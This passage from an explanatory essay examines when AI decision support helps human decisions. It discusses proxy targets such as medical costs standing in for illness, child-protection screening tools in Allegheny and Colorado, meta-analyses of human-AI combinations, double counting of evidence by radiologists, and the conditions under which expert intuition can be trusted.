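| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Families may avoid anyone who might report them |

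The usual test of a machine learning system measures how well it predicts the recorded outcome in new cases, not whether that outcome reflects harm. A system could predict repeat calls perfectly and still predict harm poorly.

Content validity is especially hard to establish when people disagree about what the construct means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers should at least state which meaning they are measuring, so that a dispute about values isn't mistaken for a dispute about mathematics.

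An agency could now use a language model to read its case notes and rate the harm to each child, even though nobody recorded harm as an outcome. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. The agency would need to check that the model gives the same file the same rating twice. It would also need to compare the ratings with evidence outside the notes, such as medical examinations, because a model given only the notes may reproduce what caseworkers tend to notice.

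### When cost stood in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so the health systems use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital.

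The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the predictions with patients' actual costs and health.

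Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. Whatever the reasons, the algorithm used cost to measure health, so it underestimated how sick people were when they had received less care.

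They then simulated an algorithm without this gap by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance, so it overstates what a better prediction could achieve. For a more realistic estimate, they trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted.

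| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and each algorithm predicted the other two outcomes fairly well. Yet switching the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest.

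The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a way to choose the least biased of the three targets using the records of only 1,024 patients, though people still have to propose the targets.

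This was decision support for most patients, since doctors considered everyone between the two thresholds. Under the rule, the doctors' judgement should have made up for the poor proxy, but it barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each score band. That difference could easily be chance.

If the hospital had instead enrolled the same number of patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black. This group would also have had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for the patients who actually enrolled. The comparison favours the new algorithm because it uses the same outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. Some doctors may also have known that a very sick patient would refuse the programme or gain nothing from it, and administrative rules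 excluded other patients. Even so, changing the algorithm's target would have done much more for sick Black patients than asking doctors to review the scores did.

### Omitted payoffs

Sometimes a target measures one goal well but leaves out others that the decision-maker cares about. Economists call these *omitted payoffs*. A bail judge, for example, may care whether a defendant will lose their job if jailed, but a risk score covers only misconduct.

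Suppose an agency has one free investigator, who can visit only one of two families. Visiting the Lees would prevent 10 units of harm to a child and cause the family 5 units of distress. Visiting the Morans would prevent 8 units of harm and cause 1 unit of distress. A system that counts only harm to children would pick the Lees, but a worker who counts both effects would pick the Morans, because the net benefit is 7 units rather than 5. A researcher who looked only at harm to children would record the worker's choice as a mistake.

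Agencies usually have several goals, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that political compromise between many groups often shapes these goals, making them hard to combine into a single target. But a careless worker can excuse almost any bad decision by claiming to have pursued a goal that the score leaves out. An agency can test this claim by having workers name the goal when they depart from the score, and then checking whether their choices advance it.

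### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader objection. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predicted grades. The term doesn't cover a college that admits everyone above a fixed test score, or one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

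In one hypothetical case, a state replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. The state hopes to license 10% more teenagers and have 15% fewer accidents among them. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model to predict speeding violations instead. Neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass decide they must be safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can explain the decision to them.

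Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to such systems:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target differs from what people care about.
- The training data differ from the cases the system will meet.
- Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately.
- Technical fixes can't remove differences in performance between groups.
- Proper appeals use up the savings.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

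They examined eight real applications and found at least partial evidence for every objection in each. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. At present, critics have to prove that it does harm.

The first objection would hold even with a perfect target. The child in the greatest danger may not be the one an investigation would help most, because a social worker may already visit that family every week. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because taking the umbrella doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such policy problem in their analysis; officials nearly always need to know what their action would change.

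Other defenders of prediction compare it with the rules it replaces. In a paper that Wang and colleagues discuss, Johnson and Zhang argue that welfare rules have vague goals and crude categories, such as an income limit combined with a minimum household size. They add that interest groups get their favoured categories included and that hardly anyone tests whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues reply that agencies could test their rules, and that a simple formula is often about as accurate as machine learning.

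The case against predicting individuals' futures is strongest where there is a decent alternative that avoids it, such as a minimum driving age. It is weaker where an agency can't help everyone. An agency that can investigate only 30% of the families it hears about has to choose which ones. A worker who chooses by judgement is also making predictions, but without stating what is being predicted, and with no published error rate.

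The criticism also applies to decision support. Wang and colleagues say it applies more strongly the more closely a system fits their definition, and they mention scores that a human weighs with other factors as a borderline case. In their 2023 draft they call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they say that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

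Some researchers want to keep using machine learning but apply it to a different question. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend methods that estimate what would happen to a person with and without help, or that learn directly whom to help. The four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* later joined a larger group that wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which also seeks to connect predictions with the actions that follow them. With these methods, someone still has to decide which result counts as better.

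### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool for its child protection hotline in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. When someone reported a family, one model estimated the probability that each child would enter foster care, and another estimated the probability of a further report. The tool converted these probabilities to scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

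Neither event is the same as harm. A further report requires someone to notice a problem and call. Suppose two children each have a 10% chance of suffering abuse. One goes to school, where staff would notice and report 80% of abuse. The other is a toddler at home, where people would report only 30%. If we ignore false alarms, the chance of a further report is 8% for the first child and 3% for the second. A model that predicted reports perfectly would rate the schoolchild as nearly three times as risky, although both children are equally likely to be abused.

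Foster care placement is rarer and more serious, but officials and courts decide when it happens. If they used to remove children more readily from poor homes than from equally dangerous rich ones, the model will repeat that pattern in its predictions. The developers of a similar tool in Colorado accepted this weakness because removal is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's records.

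### Staff who noticed faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny gave researchers a rare chance to test how staff respond to wrong scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could miss part of a family's history and show the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores that workers should have seen. They analyzed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

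Workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but among cases that met the threshold for supervisor approval it rose from 58% to 71%. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to skip, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

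De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff need the freedom to contradict a tool, and the evidence is good for this kind of error. But the workers could still look up the correct history, and they had learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well.

But this study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool should have calculated. If the properly calculated score overstated the risk for poor families, a worker who followed it would count as having made no error. The researchers also checked how often investigated families went on to receive services. The results supported the workers' choices, but providing services is also the agency's decision. The data end in December 2017, and the county has since revised the tool.

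### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025) used a measure from outside the agency in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see a risk score for only some families, and each family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

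The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal to foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves. It did not take the new allegation into account. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

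Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | Down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
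| Children in the worst 1% on the index | Down 60% | 0.004 |
| Hospital visits for injuries | Down 21% | 0.068 |
| Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment | Down 16% | 0.585 |

Every component of the index improved without the teams investigating more families. The evidence is still weaker than the 21% effect might make it seem. The main result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold, and Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the test of the worst 1%. Hospital visits are also a proxy, since they leave out children whom nobody takes to a doctor, but they depend much less on the agency's own decisions than foster care does.

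A different choice of proxy would have changed the conclusion about the Colorado tool. Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on further reports or removals, the two outcomes that Allegheny's first tool predicted. An agency that used only its own records to evaluate the Colorado tool might have concluded that it had no effect.

The teams did not investigate families with high scores any more often than before, but they chose better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children the teams decided not to investigate later had fewer worrying hospital visits. When teams had the score, they mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their meeting notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new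 report added. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have been a useful reminder.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation after some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Some children whom workers had investigated would have been skipped under this rule, and the simulation assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that skipping them would have left them no worse off. With realistic benefits from an investigation, workers with the tool still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore plausible for harm, but not established.

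The evidence on fairness is mixed. When workers did not have the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared when workers used the tool, although the sample included only about 170 Black children. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers investigated. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant reduction in inequalities in harm, but the February 2026 version attributes that result to a software error. The estimated reductions are still large but no longer statistically significant.

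Other counties in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California use similar tools. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills cite it as an example of states hesitating to use such tools for fear of built-in bias. Dropping a tool for that reason doesn't show whether children were safer with it or without it.

### Whether an undefined outcome favours support

The Colorado trial supports half of the rule's reasoning, that workers can weigh things no target includes, such as what the caller has just said. But developers who can't define a good outcome also can't define what the advice should predict. They have to pick a proxy, and the advice brings that proxy into the human's decision. For example, a doctor who sees that a patient is at the 60th percentile for "risk" may assume the number measures illness when it measures medical bills.

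| Setting | What the score predicted | What staff could also see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic hospital | Medical costs | Health records and insurance claims | Doctors corrected little of the racial bias |
| Allegheny County | Foster care and further reports | The call and the correct case history | Workers often noticed miscalculated scores |
| Colorado county | Foster care | The new allegation and the case history | Fewer hospital visits associated with maltreatment |

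In all three places, staff had more information than the score gave them, so extra information alone doesn't explain the different results. It may matter more that Colorado's workers knew what the score left out. Before the trial, they practised on example cases. In one, a child had no history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, so workers had to investigate despite the low score. Doctors could have corrected the hospital's score only if they knew that equally sick patients had different medical bills because of their race, a pattern they couldn't see in any single patient's file. Three studies with such different designs can't prove this explanation.

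An undefined outcome can therefore be a reason to avoid decision support as well as automation. If a proxy fails tests of construct validity, an agency should look for a better target before asking staff to compensate for a bad one. If it can't find one, staff may make better decisions without a score.

An agency could also offer support that doesn't require choosing an outcome to predict. If Grimon and Mills are right that the Colorado score helped mainly by condensing a family's history, a language model could do the same by summarising the file. The summary might leave out an important visit, so the agency would have to check a sample of summaries against the full files. It could also run a trial like Colorado's, giving some teams a score, some a summary and some neither, and compare the children's later hospital records.

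A score or a summary can't resolve conflicting goals or disagreements about values. Politicians or the agency's leadership have to do that, as with the priorities of the repairs office. Until they do, whether a family with an empty fridge is given money or investigated will depend on which worker answers the call.

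## Whether AI advice improves human decisions

The rule recommends decision support on the assumption that the worker who answers the call will decide better with an AI's advice than without it. Even if she does, the AI alone might decide better than she does with its advice. An agency that is free to automate therefore needs to check for complementarity, meaning that the worker and the AI together decide better than either would alone. Where the law requires a human decision, the advice only needs to improve the worker's decisions.

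### When an override pays

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a worker who reads each recommendation overrides 15 of them. Because each decision is yes or no, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. If 40% of her overrides are right, she corrects 6 of the AI's mistakes and turns 9 of its correct answers into mistakes, so together they get 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 right. If she would have got 80 right alone, the advice helped her get seven more right, but the AI alone would have got three more right than they did together.

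The combined accuracy of a worker and an AI is a + r(2q − 1), where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of cases the worker overrides, and q is the share of those overrides that are right. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

Improving on the AI's decisions by overriding them is hard, even for a skilled worker. If the worker had picked her 15 cases at random, only 1.5 of the overrides would have been right on average. She gets 6 right, four times as many, which takes skill, but she still makes the results worse because the other 9 are wrong.

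Overriding the AI correctly also gets harder as the AI improves. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes five mistakes in 100 cases. A worker who still overrides 15 must be wrong at least 10 times, so the pair can get at most 90 right. She can help only by overriding less often, which requires her to notice that the AI has improved.

In tasks with more than two possible answers, such as diagnosis, overrides improve accuracy only if the human is right more often than the AI in the cases she changes. Some mistakes also matter more than others. Suppose the worker's six corrections find abused children the AI would have missed, and her nine mistakes send investigators to safe families. Her overrides are worthwhile if missing an abused child is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless visit.

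### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium.

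| Performance of the combination | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where humans beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

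People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did somewhat better than either alone, but with only 34 results this could be chance. Deciding a benefit claim is a decision task, while drafting the letter that explains the decision is a creation task, so the better results for creation tasks are no reason to expect better decisions on claims.

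One set of experiments shows how much people's own ability matters. The researchers varied the task but kept the screen design, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. The AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

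This pattern gives the rule some support. If officials are better than AI at unstructured tasks or tasks with scarce data, officials advised by AI may well do better there than either would alone. But officials aren't always better at such tasks. Dawes's simple formulas beat the average human judge even with few cases, and Microsoft's diagnostic system beat generalist physicians at diagnosing difficult diseases. AI has also improved greatly since mid-2023 and now outperforms people at more tasks, and combining people with AI did badly in tasks where AI outperformed people.

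Results varied very widely around the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues could only partly explain why. They also compared each combination with whichever of the human or the AI turned out to be better alone, but an agency has to choose in advance. An agency that doesn't know whether its staff or its software is better might reasonably prefer the combination as a hedge, but it could also test all three on past cases to see which performs best.

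### Explanations and feedback

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to learn how to use the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 studies that reported these experiments. Participants in a typical study had a single session with about 30 cases, got no practice, and never found out the right answers. They therefore couldn't learn how reliable the AI was, let alone which cases it got wrong.

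Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback. The figures are again Hedges' g relative to the better of the two parties, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI's advice came with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

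Combinations with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better party. The figure of 0.30 for combinations with both explanations and feedback is much less certain, because it comes from only 24 results. Its range includes zero, so these combinations may not have outperformed the better party. There is stronger evidence that feedback was associated with better results when people had explanations (estimated difference 0.60, range 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

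All of this evidence is correlational. Only 10 of the 74 studies included any feedback, and none compared feedback with no feedback under otherwise identical conditions. Researchers may have offered feedback mainly in tasks that are easy to learn. The direction of the effects stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other features Vaccaro's team had recorded, but the studies may also differ in unrecorded ways.

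In three studies where learning could be tracked from case to case, people gradually came to follow an AI that was better than they were, if they had useful signals to learn from. This brings the accuracy of the person and AI together closer to that of the AI alone. To exceed the AI's accuracy, people also have to learn when *not* to follow it.

Explanations seem to add little to the benefit of AI advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who got AI advice with explanations did better than people with no advice, but only slightly better than people who got the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias also tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

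One plausible reason is that an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. A worker may be persuaded that a family is high risk "because of three earlier reports," but she can't tell whether three reports indicate danger unless she learns what happened to other families with three reports. The problem may be greater with language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation. But they can also answer a worker's questions, which the systems in most of these experiments could not, so the results may not apply to them.

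### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse advice by overlooking how much of it they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Among 100,000 patients, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who are sick and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so a patient she flags has a 6.5% chance of being sick. If the AI relies on entirely different evidence, she and the AI will both flag 49 sick patients and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance of being sick.

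Suppose instead that the doctor and the AI always read an X-ray the same way. The AI's flag then adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence will think it is 83%. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when the mistake matters. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number, such as how many months a tenant will need to pay off her arrears. Both draw on a common pool of equally reliable facts and on general knowledge of such cases.

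Suppose the general knowledge is worth as much as *g* facts, the official has *h* facts about the tenant, and the AI has *a*. In suitable units, the expected squared error is 1/(*g* + *h*) when the official decides alone and 1/(*g* + *a*) when the AI does.

The official sees the AI's estimate but not the facts behind it. She gives the estimate the weight that a new facts would deserve, although she already has s of them. She therefore acts as if she had T = g + h + a separate facts, and her expected squared error becomes:

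1/T + 2s/T²

The first term is the error she would have if all T facts were separate. The second is the penalty for the s facts she counts twice.

Suppose g and h are both 12. The next table gives the errors as a percentage of the error the official makes alone.

| Facts the AI has | Of these, facts the official also has | AI alone | Official with AI | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 160 | 102 | Official alone |
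| 12 | 8 | 100 | 96 | Official with AI |
| 15 | 10 | 89 | 93 | AI alone |
| 3 | 1 | 160 | 95 | Official with AI |
| 15 | 5 | 89 | 77 | Official with AI |
| 30 | 10 | 57 | 61 | AI alone |

In the top three rows, the official has two-thirds of the AI's facts. Advice from an AI with three facts makes her judgments slightly less accurate, because it gives her only one new fact and she counts the other two twice. An AI with 12 facts helps her. An AI with 15 facts is more accurate alone than she is with its advice, even though she has two facts that it lacks. If she allowed for the overlap, her error would fall to 86, less than the AI's 89.

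In the bottom three rows, she knows a third of what the AI knows. Even a weak AI helps her, and the pair remains best until the AI has about 24 facts. Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps this kind of decision-maker if she knows less than half of what the AI knows. When the overlap is very large (over three-quarters in this example), the pair is never best. The official should decide alone until the AI knows as much as she does, and then the AI should decide alone.

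A more accurate AI therefore does not always give more useful advice. An agency may help its staff more with a system that finds what they tend to miss than with one that confirms what they already know. Amin and colleagues suggest training systems for this purpose.

Amin and colleagues also conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep counting evidence twice, automation eventually becomes the best choice. This assumes that the AI estimates the number that matters and that its error shrinks as it gets more facts. An AI that predicts medical costs instead of illness can get better at predicting costs while still misjudging who is sick. Amin and colleagues did not measure the overlap in evidence in any real task, so an agency can't determine the best arrangement from their formulas alone.

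### Radiologists who had a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of double counting among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists judged how likely it was that chest X-rays showed various abnormalities, sometimes with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

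The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions and a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists', so the radiologists did have useful information to add.

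When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their assessments moved 18% closer to them. The predictions helped when they indicated with confidence that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when they were uncertain, so the gains and losses cancelled out on average.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists made two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which the researchers call *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading of the X-ray as independent of their own.

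Automation neglect alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth. Double counting, however, can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 40% chance of disease. The AI detects the same shadow and puts the chance at 30%. That is still well above the rate among all patients, so if she treats it as fresh evidence of disease, she will raise her estimate when she should lower it. The data fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct use would have lowered them.

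The experiment tested an image classifier from 2019, and the radiologists assessed old cases remotely. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to generative AI. But their explanation doesn't depend on the AI being old or weak, since the classifier was better than most of the radiologists it advised.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve, but those who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. Caplin and colleagues had found much the same in a different task, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). That paper reports another experiment in which people also gave AI advice too little weight. To use advice well, people apparently need to know how good they are as well as how good the AI is.

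### Trusting the AI more over time

The radiologists in that experiment had little time to get used to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system over several years. An AI checked scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and alerted the radiologist when it found one. The data cover 117,063 scans from before and after the AI's introduction.

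Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alerts in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias and stopped checking them properly.

We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the rejection rate, just as we couldn't from the approval rate in the licensing office. If 12 of every 100 alerts are false, radiologists who reject exactly those 12 have the same rejection rate as radiologists who reject 12 at random and so dismiss 10 or 11 real clots.

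Staff can also agree with an AI at the same rate for different reasons. Radiologists who examined about a quarter of the alerts more closely, by moving the cursor over them, agreed with the AI on 91% of its alerts. Agreement was 81% among both those who hardly ever did this and those who did it most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some disagreed because they bypassed the alerts and others because they scrutinised them.

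Later scans offer a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, neither found one in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan in that time, and they were probably not typical.

The death rate stayed roughly the same after the hospital introduced the AI, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This is mildly reassuring about automation bias. But other things at the hospital changed too, and the death rate is a crude measure of whether radiologists were checking the alerts.

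### How frontline staff say they use advice

Child protection workers often never learn whether they were right, whereas doctors who miss a clot may find out within days. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three tools that flag or score risks to children.

Of the 13 people in Snow's study, nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgement, five described ignoring it, and one described deferring to it. These counts overlap because some people did different things in different situations. The one who deferred may just have been cautious, since she said she would investigate a child the tool rated as high risk even if her own contact with the child had raised no concerns. Snow found nobody who would drop a case against their own judgement because of a low score.

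Workers who combined the two could usually say what data the tool used and what it was trying to predict. Those who ignored the tool often couldn't, and some wrongly believed that it left out case notes. Differences in training did not explain this, because people who had received the same training understood the tool very differently. Bad experiences also mattered. One worker had visited a school about a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and then learned that the child had died.

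These interviews are weak evidence of what workers do. There were only 13, and five of the practitioners were not yet using the tool, so they had to imagine how they would. People may also describe the behaviour they think is expected of them.

The interviews are even weaker evidence that the advice helped. Nine practitioners combined the tool with their own judgement, as designers want, but the radiologists did that too and got no better on average. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias. Snow asked them about a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance, and told them that a nearly identical case had been wrongly closed the week before. Several said they would be more cautious because of the earlier case. One such case is weak evidence about the next, though it might reasonably make a worker look again at how the tool handles attendance.

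One worker said she could look at a family's history and predict that the score would be high, and that "usually I'm right". She had learned to predict the score, which is different from learning to recognise harm. If she then treats a high score as confirming her view, she is probably counting the family's history twice.

### When people can learn whom to trust

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition. Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman studied the mistakes people make when they rely on intuition. In a joint 2009 article, they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains reliable clues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

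Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The babies showed real signs of infection, and the nurses soon found out whether they were right. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the first condition because the events are too complex to predict. Recruiters often don't meet the second because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

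Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them fell ill because he had spread the infection, and this made him more confident in his predictions.

A child protection agency can create a similar trap. Suppose a worker follows a high score and sends an investigator, who finds a messy home and opens a case. The worker may take this as proof that the score was right, although the investigator might have found the same thing in many homes with low scores. If the worker overrides a high score and doesn't send an investigator, she may never hear of the family again, and so never learn whether she was right.

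People who lack feedback can't rely on how sure they feel. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein add that people become overconfident when their evidence is weak but consistent. An AI that repeats what a worker already knows gives her more of this weak but consistent evidence.

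Skill at a task also doesn't guarantee skill at using advice about it. Kahneman and Klein found that most professionals are experts in only some parts of their work. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at detecting fraud. Likewise, a social worker may judge families well but not know which AI scores to distrust. To learn that, she would have to judge each family before seeing its score and later find out what was true.

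This is a serious problem for the rule, which is to use decision support when the outcome is hard to define. In those cases, people get no feedback from which to learn when to trust the advice. The worker can't find out whether she was right to override the score if nobody can say whether the agency should have investigated the family with the empty fridge.

Scarce data causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose a caseworker in the housing office overrides the AI 30 times in a year and is right 12 times, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval for her true success rate is about 25% to 58%, so even with perfect feedback she can't tell whether her overrides do more good than harm.

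Developers need to know how decisions turned out to measure how often the AI is wrong, so a lack of feedback isn't an argument for automation. The child protection trial in Colorado also suggests that advice can help people who get little feedback. But where people can't recognise a mistake even afterwards, an agency has little reason to expect a human in charge to catch the AI's mistakes.

An agency can create some of the missing feedback by asking several experienced workers to examine a sample of closed cases in depth, then telling staff how the panel's conclusions compare with the AI's advice and with their own decisions. Agarwal and colleagues similarly used the combined opinion of specialists to measure accuracy. If the panel shares a prejudice, the feedback will spread it, so the agency should also use outside evidence, such as later hospital visits. If the agency first gave the feedback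 to a randomly chosen half of its teams, it could make the direct comparison that none of the 74 studies made.

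## Splitting a caseload between machine and human

Feedback may make workers better at using advice, but they still have to judge every case. Under deferral, the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to people, so an agency doesn't have to use full automation or decision support for the whole task.

### When the machine should decide

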